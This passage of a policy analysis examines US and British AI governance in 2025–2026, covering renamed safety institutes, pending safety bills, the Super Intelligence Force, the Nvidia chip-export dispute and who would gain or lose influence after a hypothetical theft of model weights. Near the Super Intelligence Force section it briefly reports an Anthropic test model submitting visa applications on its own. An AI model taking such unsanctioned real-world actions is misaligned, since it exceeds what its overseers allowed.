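Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes in 2023, and both had dropped "safety" from the institutes' names by mid-2025. At a summit in Paris on 11 February 2025, Vice President Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. Three days later, Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would focus on serious dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, not on bias or freedom of speech.

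In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, so he wasn't simply replacing safety with security. The center's new tasks included voluntary testing for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, assessing foreign AI systems, and opposing foreign rules it considered burdensome to American companies.

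Both changes match the expected pattern, in which tests for weapons and cyber capability survive and work on bias is lost, but neither followed a theft. A new president with a deregulatory programme explains the American change at least as well as fear of China does. Britain's timing suggests that it wanted to please Washington, though the British government had made AI central to its plans for economic growth a month earlier.

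The two institutes also gave up less safety work than their new names suggest. The British institute launched a £15 million fund for alignment research in July 2025, so it was still working on the danger that people might lose control of AI. Khlaaf and West criticize it for relying on capability tests, but it already relied on them under its old name. The American centre still works with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on a voluntary basis. The June draft would have given it a permanent basis in law and authorized $100 million a year for three years. Lutnick changed the centre's name as commerce secretary, and without that legal basis a commerce secretary can change its work just as easily.

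### Safety and security policy in autumn 2026

Autumn 2026 is a better test, because Congress was tightening chip controls while safety bills were also pending.

| Policy | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Three bills on chip exports | Negotiators had agreed to include them in the defence act, with votes still to come |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Signed by Trump and six technology companies in September, with no legal force |
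| State frontier safety laws | California's in force, New York's due to take effect in January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act | Under revision, with no floor vote |
| House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus | Launched on 19 November, with no power to make rules |

The chip bills were clearly further along than the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July and which contains the safety part of their earlier draft. The act would require risk-management plans, incident reports, independent audits and continuing assessments, with duties that depend on the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought the whole package could be ready for a vote in December. By the end of November, Trahan was rewriting the bill.

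The White House accord commits the companies to internal controls and outside auditors. That might reduce pressure for a law, because a company can tell Congress that it already has an auditor. If so, a voluntary promise would have displaced regulation, and export controls would have played no part.

### Three events with different effects

Three events shaped AI policy in these months, and their effects are easy to confuse. The first was the series of hacking incidents. The Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) reports that news of OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face broke in the same week that Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act. They had published the draft in June, so the breach did not create the bill. The breach made safety legislation seem more urgent and led to the September letter and Senator Josh Hawley's investigation of OpenAI.

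The announcement of the new caucus, *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, 2026), also gives the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic as the reason for forming it. The announcement does not mention Nvidia, although the three leaders launched the caucus at the height of the Nvidia affair, on the day a House chairman released the government's chip licensing records. Seven of the 26 founding members are Republicans, which *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) calls notable because the White House opposes regulating AI.

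The caucus includes Ro Khanna, who asked the companies about weight theft in September, and Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee. These legislators do not seem to see security and safety as alternatives. The caucus plans to have experts and officials brief Congress soon after a serious AI incident. If a theft became public, its members could propose safety rules before the debate became only about China.

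Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in the midterm election on 3 November, so Trahan no longer needed a Republican partner to get a bill through the House. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she might proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. In June she had accepted a three-year freeze on state laws as part of a bipartisan compromise, but her new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also expand incident reporting and add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. The election most likely explains the change, though the hacking incidents may explain the wider reporting duties.

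A stronger bill could be harder to enact. Democrats will be well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto, and Trump has said that AI needs no new guardrails. If the FRONTIER Act fails in 2027, it may be because of an ordinary dispute between a president and the opposing party. The states could act sooner, since Democrats also won full control of six more state governments.

The Nvidia affair mostly helped chip controls. There is little sign that it delayed safety legislation, because the safety bills were already waiting for a hearing or a floor vote in September, six weeks before the first report about Jensen Huang. The affair may have taken up staff time in November, but Democrats and their allies planned to use the new Congress to investigate both Nvidia and AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents. On 30 November, the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI also repeated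 their calls for tighter guardrails (Grande, 2026).

In autumn 2026, Congress was adding security measures faster than safety rules, but it had not visibly given up on the safety rules. This period may understate how much a theft would displace safety regulation, because the hacking incidents had given safety advocates fresh examples of harm and AI had become an election issue. If a theft happened in a year without accidents, advocates would have much less evidence and public attention to counter arguments about China.

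### How to tell displacement from addition

After a theft, the following changes would help to distinguish displacement from addition.

| What to check | Sign of displacement | Sign of addition |
|---|---|---|
| Bills | Sponsors drop a safety bill or remove its safety duties to pass a security bill | Both kinds of bill keep moving, even at different speeds |
| Staff and budgets | Evaluators move from studying American models to studying Chinese ones, and nobody replaces them | Agencies receive new money for the security work |
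| Deadlines | Officials delay a safety duty and give competition with China or secrecy as the reason | Existing duties take effect on time |

A setback to safety regulation counts as displacement only if security concerns caused it. If New York postponed its frontier law because companies had sued, the delay would not count, even if it came a month after a theft. When a bill never gets a vote, the best evidence of displacement would be cosponsors withdrawing their support and citing China, or a chairman replacing a scheduled safety hearing with one on espionage.

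*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) scores the text of AI policies separately on safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and industrial policy. A researcher could use it to score every federal AI bill from the year before a theft and the year after. If national security scores rose, level safety scores would suggest that security measures were added to safety regulation, while falling safety scores would suggest that they displaced it.

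The scores measure only what a text emphasizes, so they would not show that a safety law was going unenforced. They could also overstate displacement. The members who wrote to House leaders in September used national security language to win support for safety rules, and more sponsors would probably do the same after a theft. A rise in that language might then mean that safety bills were attracting new supporters.

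## Who gains and who loses influence

A theft would change who makes AI policy as well as the policy itself, and the change in who makes it could last longer. Congress created the National Nuclear Security Administration during the Cox affair, and the agency still runs the American weapons programme more than 25 years later.

An observer can check four signs of influence before and after a theft: legal authority over a subject, a budget for the staff who use that authority, access to secret information, and the power to block a measure. Access to secret information determines who can dispute the official account of the theft. The power to block includes the power to delay a measure until it no longer matters. Companies and private groups have no legal authority of this kind, so the equivalent signs for them are contracts, invitations to meetings and successful lawsuits.

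### The intelligence agencies and the Super Intelligence Force

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, already leads the White House's work on AI, although no theft has come to light. In mid-September 2026 President Trump announced an "AI Force" in response to industry leaders who wanted to slow down, according to *Dark models* (Lee, 2026). By 4 October it had become the Super Intelligence Force, and Trump had chosen Clayton to lead it. Clayton is a corporate lawyer who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term and began working in intelligence only in August (Financial Express, *Who is Jay Clayton?*). *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) notes that he now leads discussions of domestic technology and economic policy, which is unusual work for a spy chief.

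Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton leads the Super Intelligence Force with officials from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. None of the named leaders comes from the Commerce Department, which licenses AI exports.

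*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes the force's first official meeting, on 15 October. The members adopted a charter that gives them until about mid-February 2027 to settle how the government should handle AI. They also commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, is to build a system through which laboratories warn the government about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The leaders told companies that they would not tolerate late warnings, but discussed no new laws or rules.

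The Force therefore scores unevenly on the four signs. Clayton has access to secrets and oversees an intelligence budget of more than $70 billion a year, though that money is not for regulating AI companies. According to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, the charter limits the Force to existing powers. It can summon a laboratory after a theft, but it needs another agency to restrict or punish the laboratory.

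A theft would still strengthen Clayton's position. He would advise the president on who took the weights, help decide how much of the evidence to publish, and lead the policy response. Few people outside the intelligence agencies could contradict him. The Justice Department and the FBI would also gain influence, because they would investigate the theft and decide whether to indict anyone. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* explains that the department set up its own AI task force in October, partly to counter misuse of AI by foreign states. At the task force's request, prosecutors must notify it before they open AI investigations or file charges.

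These gains would reverse if the agencies had known about the intruders and failed to warn the company. Counterintelligence is part of Clayton's job, so Congress could treat the theft as his failure. An agency can lose work after such a failure. After hackers took the Office of Personnel Management's clearance files in 2015, the government permanently moved the office's background investigations to the Pentagon.

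AI policy controlled by intelligence officials also extends beyond foreign enemies. Stan reports that the Force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. That is a problem with a model's behaviour, which one would expect a safety regulator to handle.

### Do security officials always win?

People who fear securitization often assume that security officials get their way once an issue concerns national security. The 2026 dispute over Nvidia's chips is a good test of this assumption because nearly every senior security official was on the same side.

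Caputo and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, base their account on six unnamed sources. In May, a highly classified memo warned President Trump about Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang of Megaspeed. Trump approved action against companies suspected of diverting chips to China that month and again in August, but the Commerce Department did not carry it out. At one meeting, Bessent, Clayton and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth pressed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and his export chief, Jeffrey Kessler, to act, but they refused.

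On 5 November, a week after the spying story broke, Bessent confronted Lutnick again in the Situation Room. Hegseth sided with Bessent, as did the trade representative and Marco Rubio, who is both secretary of state and national security adviser. Lutnick said he needed to check with the president, so they went to the Oval Office. Trump telephoned Elon Musk, who supported the controls, while Lutnick warned that they would start a trade war. Trump approved the controls for the third time. Outside the room, Lutnick offered to come back with options.

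A Commerce spokeswoman denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick, and the unnamed sources may have wanted to make him look bad, but other evidence supports the main point. Political Wire's *Howard Lutnick Took Softer Line On Nvidia* (2026) quotes a *New York Times* report that Lutnick had clashed with top officials over chip sales for a year. The delay is also visible in the public Entity List. As of 12 November, the department had added no one to it since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade, according to The Business Times' *Lutnick stalled Trump crackdown on diversion of Nvidia chips to China*.

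The security officials lost for about six months, even with the president's stated approval. They began to win only after the affair became public, when Commerce issued its remote-access rule and then listed Megaspeed. Publicity helped them get these measures, but it did not stop Trump from pressing Nvidia to reinstate Huang.

Both camps claimed to be protecting the country, so this was not simply a conflict between security and commerce. Huang had persuaded Trump and Lutnick that selling weaker chips to China was good for security because it kept China dependent on American technology. The Commerce Department could also move very fast against a company with less protection, as its June letter to Anthropic showed.

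The president's favour matters most when a measure requires the executive branch to act, such as by refusing a licence or enforcing a law. Trump kept TikTok running by declining to enforce a law against it. A statute that bans a sale leaves him less discretion, which is one reason security officials and their allies in Congress wanted the chip bills in the defence act. If the stolen weights belonged to a laboratory the president disliked, officials could impose controls on that laboratory with little resistance, but they might wait for months again if the remedy would hurt a company he favoured.

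After a theft, Treasury and the National Security Council would probably gain influence over Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, since they had argued for a harder line. But neither Treasury nor the council can issue export licences. If Congress responded by creating a new control on model weights, the Commerce Department's licensing bureau would gain jurisdiction and probably staff, even if Lutnick had lost every policy argument. Lau and colleagues report that House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings linked to Lutnick's family influenced his decisions. A new secretary could restore much of the department's standing.

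### The technical institute, Congress and the states

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's technical AI institute, is part of the Commerce Department and shares the department's weak position. Other bodies have recently received several jobs the center might have done, including designating covered frontier models, writing the Force's risk report and building its reporting system.

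After a theft, the centre's best asset would be its testers. Someone would have to establish what the stolen model can do and check whether new Chinese models show the same abilities, and the centre already compares Chinese and American models. Companies may also prefer to show their models to civilian scientists. The centre would gain lasting influence only if Congress established it in law and gave it its own budget. Otherwise, intelligence officials could borrow its staff and take over its tasks.

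In Congress, a theft would favour the committees that handle intelligence, armed services and export controls, which can hold classified hearings and attach their proposals to the annual defence act. The Senate Banking Committee can also block measures, since the chip bills needed its chairman's approval.

Committee chairs also compete with each other over jurisdiction. Lau and colleagues report that Hakeem Jeffries, who expects to become speaker in January, had declined to rule out a select panel on AI. Some incoming chairs then lobbied against it to protect their own jurisdictions. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen had backed a joint committee on AI, but he lost the Democratic leadership election to Chuck Schumer, who has not taken a position. A theft would be a strong argument for a new panel, but it would also give every existing chair a reason to hold hearings before one is formed.

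The House Energy and Commerce Committee, which handles the proposed safety rules, has the most influence to lose. Its position would improve if investigators found that the company had concealed the theft, because the debate would then be about the company's conduct. Safety could remain part of the discussion even if the issue moved to the intelligence committees, because Jim Himes, the likely next chairman of House Intelligence, belongs to the new AI safety caucus.

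State governments would lose influence because courts leave them little room in foreign affairs. In 2000 the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that penalized companies for doing business with Burma, because it interfered with federal sanctions. Federal lawyers could use a theft to argue that AI had also become a matter of foreign policy, although a state law on testing AI models is not a sanctions law. The Justice Department's new task force has already absorbed an earlier one that the administration created to challenge state AI laws in court.

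The states, however, would gain influence if Congress argued about the theft for a year and passed nothing, because they already have laws in force, while Congress mostly has bills. Lau and colleagues count new Democratic attorneys general in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas, who could investigate a careless company under ordinary consumer protection or data security law.

### Frontier laboratories

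If the laboratory whose weights were stolen accepted closer government supervision in exchange for help with security, it would be better protected but have less freedom. The government would probably make the other leading laboratories the same offer.

A company blamed for the theft might lose less influence than one would expect. In 2023 Chinese hackers used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the email of American officials, including the commerce secretary. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and outside experts, concluded in 2024 that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture needed an overhaul. Microsoft's president accepted responsibility before a House committee. Microsoft kept its government business because agencies could hardly work without its software.

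A frontier laboratory would have similar protection if the government relied on its models, as the Pentagon relied on Claude while punishing Anthropic. But the government can choose among several laboratories, and replacing a model is easier than replacing an entire department's email and document systems. A laboratory that reported the theft within days would be in a much better position than one that waited for a newspaper to find out.

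A theft would also make it harder for the industry to write its own rules. Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Clayton may let AI companies set up a self-regulatory organization for safety and security standards. Clayton knows this arrangement from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises such a body for stockbrokers. The government would find it awkward to let companies that had just failed to guard a model set the standards, unless it kept the power to reject them.

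### Chipmakers, contractors and open-weight developers

Nvidia's influence now depends heavily on whether Congress or the White House makes a decision. On 3 December, while Jensen Huang faced hostile senators, Trump's officials met representatives of Nvidia and five other companies to discuss the White House accord on AI. Nvidia has also looked for Democratic lobbyists before the new Congress meets, according to Lau and colleagues. A theft would hurt the company if the thief were running the stolen model on smuggled Nvidia chips. If the thief used Huawei's chips, Nvidia could argue that export controls had driven a Chinese customer to a Chinese supplier. American buyers would need Nvidia's products either way, so the company would lose political influence but little of its American market.

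Security contractors are the most predictable winners. Laboratories would need secure buildings, background checks, monitoring software and cleared staff, and few could provide all of these themselves. Contractors also help define the threat they are paid to address, as sellers of secure communications did in The Cipher Brief. But a contractor can lose its government work if hackers get in through its systems. Hackers breached USIS, the largest private provider of federal background checks, in 2014. The government ended its contracts within weeks, though the firm also faced fraud accusations, and its parent company filed for bankruptcy the next year.

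It is less clear whether open-weight developers would gain or lose influence. The government considered restrictions on Chinese open models in July 2026, after officials accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model. Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta responded with an open letter warning against "premature restrictions" on open weights. TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta* reports that OpenAI also signed it.

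Anthropic published its own position a few days later. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good." He wanted the government to restrict exports of advanced chips, prevent large-scale distillation and require safety tests for sufficiently powerful models, whether open or closed.

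The major American companies in this dispute disagree about conditions, since none of them asked for a general ban. Their positions fit their businesses fairly well. Nvidia sells chips to people who run downloaded models, Microsoft rents out computing power, and Meta and OpenAI have both released open weights. Anthropic sells access to closed models and would have to pass its proposed tests anyway.

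A theft could help either supporters of mandatory testing or supporters of open weights. Supporters of testing could ask why a company should be free to publish a model as dangerous as the one a foreign state had just stolen. Supporters of open weights could reply that keeping the model closed had failed to protect it, and that America needs its own open models to compete with Chinese ones. The argument for testing would probably prevail for the most capable models, since a theft would draw attention to the fact that nobody can recall a model once it has been copied. The argument for open weights would gain support if the stolen model appeared online and little harm followed, or if Washington began to fund American open models as industrial policy.

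### Safety organizations, civil liberties groups and evaluators

Safety organizations that support chip controls, such as the AI Policy Institute, would gain allies. So would Americans for Responsible Innovation, led by former congressman Brad Carson, which backs tighter controls. Supporting the controls gives these groups something to offer legislators who care about China but have little interest in misaligned models.

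AI safety groups that help legislators pass chip laws would gain influence over safety policy only if those legislators supported safety laws in return. Some might. Josh Hawley, who introduced the 2025 bill to cut off AI trade with China, also joined the Democrat Richard Blumenthal that year on a bill to require federal testing of advanced AI. But if the groups helped pass three chip laws and got no testing law, they would have helped other people's campaigns and gained little for their own. Safety organizations that oppose the race with China altogether would find it even harder to be heard.

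Civil liberties groups have little power to stop a security bill in Congress, so they depend on the courts. In the 1990s the Electronic Frontier Foundation supported Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who challenged export controls on encryption software as a restriction of speech. An appeals court sided with him in 1999 but later withdrew its opinion. The government relaxed the controls in 2000, a change American software companies had also wanted. When civil liberties groups supported TikTok, a foreign-owned company, the Supreme Court ruled unanimously against the company. After a theft, these groups would be most likely to win if the government tried to censor research papers, and least likely if it restricted only weight files.

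Trump said the Super Intelligence Force would consult public interest groups and religious organizations, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Consultation would give critics access to officials, but it would not give them a vote or let them see the secret evidence.

Outside evaluators may get more work but less independence. The companies that signed the White House accord agreed to hire external auditors for model safety by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Their board committees are to review compliance by the end of January. An auditor that a company chooses and pays can see more than an outsider, but it may have to keep its findings private. A theft would increase demand for security audits, which established security firms can do, more than it would increase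 demand for research into how models behave.

Evaluators who are independent of the companies could still depend on the government. In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board while they were investigating the Salt Typhoon intrusions. Evaluators would be more secure if a law required audits, protected the auditors and made companies publish the results.

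### Allied governments and their companies

Tighter American controls, such as those in the MATCH Act, would give allied governments less say over their own companies. ASML would lose sales in China because of the theft of an American company's model.

The Dutch government has some leverage in return. ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, including Nvidia's, so Washington has a reason to keep the Dutch cooperative. In 2024 the Netherlands took over the licensing of some older ASML machines from the United States. Withholding machines from American suppliers would be a far stronger move, but it would also hurt ASML.

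Allies can also gain influence by knowing something Washington doesn't. In 2014 Dutch intelligence officers broke into the network of a Russian hacking group and warned the Americans about its attack on the State Department, according to the newspaper *de Volkskrant*. If an allied agency discovered the theft of an American model, its government could expect to take part in the response. That government would have much less influence if the thieves had copied the weights from a data centre in its own country.

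### Chinese-born researchers and the China Initiative

Chinese-born researchers have the most to lose, and many would suffer even if the thief were a hacker who had never been to America. They would face questions about their loyalty, restrictions on their access to weights and perhaps licence requirements, without being able to see the evidence behind them. Wen Ho Lee's prosecution showed how far suspicion can go in one case, but the China Initiative is a better guide to how suspicion affects a whole profession.

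The Justice Department ran the China Initiative from November 2018 to February 2022 to prosecute economic espionage and trade secret theft linked to China. The department never clearly defined which cases belonged to the initiative, so journalists at *MIT Technology Review* built their own database. By December 2021 they had found 77 cases with more than 150 defendants. Nearly 90 percent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and about a quarter had been convicted. Many of the others were in China, where American courts couldn't reach them, or were still awaiting trial, so the low conviction rate doesn't mean the rest were innocent. Only about a quarter of the cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act, and a growing number accused academics of failing to disclose ties to China.

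Some of the espionage cases were serious. A jury convicted Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, of trying to steal jet engine technology from GE Aviation, and a judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison. Prosecutors did much worse in their cases against academics. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, a professor at the University of Tennessee, after a mistrial, and prosecutors dropped their charges against Gang Chen of MIT. Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist with no Chinese ancestry who had lied about his ties to a Chinese university, was one of the few academics convicted by a jury.

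When the department ended the initiative, Matthew Olsen, the head of its National Security Division, said he had found no evidence that prosecutors acted out of bias. But he accepted that the programme had created a harmful impression that the government treated people with ties to China differently.

Several studies have tried to measure how scientists responded. Yu Xie of Princeton and colleagues used the affiliations on published papers to track scientists of Chinese descent who began their careers in the United States. The number who left rose from 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021, with a faster increase after 2018. About two-thirds of those who left in 2021 went to China. The same researchers surveyed 1,304 Chinese-origin scientists at American universities and found that 72 percent did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61 percent had thought about leaving.

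These figures do not isolate the initiative's effect. The pandemic, visa rules and generous Chinese recruitment programmes affected the same people, and scientists who felt threatened may have been more willing to answer the survey. Using a comparison group, Robert Flynn, Britta Glennon and colleagues found that between 2016 and 2019 ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16 percent less likely to enter an American doctoral programme and more likely to choose another English-speaking country. That period began before the initiative, so the wider tension with China probably mattered too.

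A repeat after a weight theft could therefore send skilled people and their knowledge to China, the country Washington was trying to keep behind. In September 2024 the House voted 237 to 180 to revive a similar programme, but the Senate did not take up the bill. Revival would be much more likely if a Chinese insider were named in the theft, while an American insider would weaken the case for it.

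Chinese-born researchers do have some power, because the laboratories need them. Lutnick, for instance, had to exempt Anthropic's foreign employees from his June restrictions. After a theft, companies would probably fight hard for their leading scientists, but they might do less for a student or junior engineer with a stalled visa application.

### The likely distribution

The table below assumes that the government publicly blames China for the theft. The predictions about open-weight developers and safety organizations are the least certain.

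| Actor | Likely change in influence | What would reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence agencies and the Super Intelligence Force | Gain | They knew about the intruders and gave no warning |
| Treasury and National Security Council | Gain | The remedy would hurt a company the president favours |
| Commerce Department | Secretary loses | A new control on weights or a new secretary |
| Technical AI institute | Loses | A legal basis and its own budget |
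| Security and export control committees | Gain | The company concealed the theft |
| States | Lose | Congress passes nothing |
| Frontier laboratories | Gain protection, lose autonomy | The government depends on the company's models |
| Nvidia | Loses if its chips run the stolen model | The thief uses Chinese chips, or the president steps in |
| Security contractors | Gain | A contractor was the way in |
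| Open-weight developers | Lose at the frontier | Washington funds American open models |
| Safety organizations that back chip controls | Gain access | Their new allies refuse to support testing |
| Civil liberties groups | Lose in Congress | The government censors research and loses in court |
| Outside evaluators | More work, less independence | A law requires published audits |
| Allied governments and ASML | Lose | An ally discovers the theft |
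| Chinese-born researchers | Lose | The thief is an American insider |
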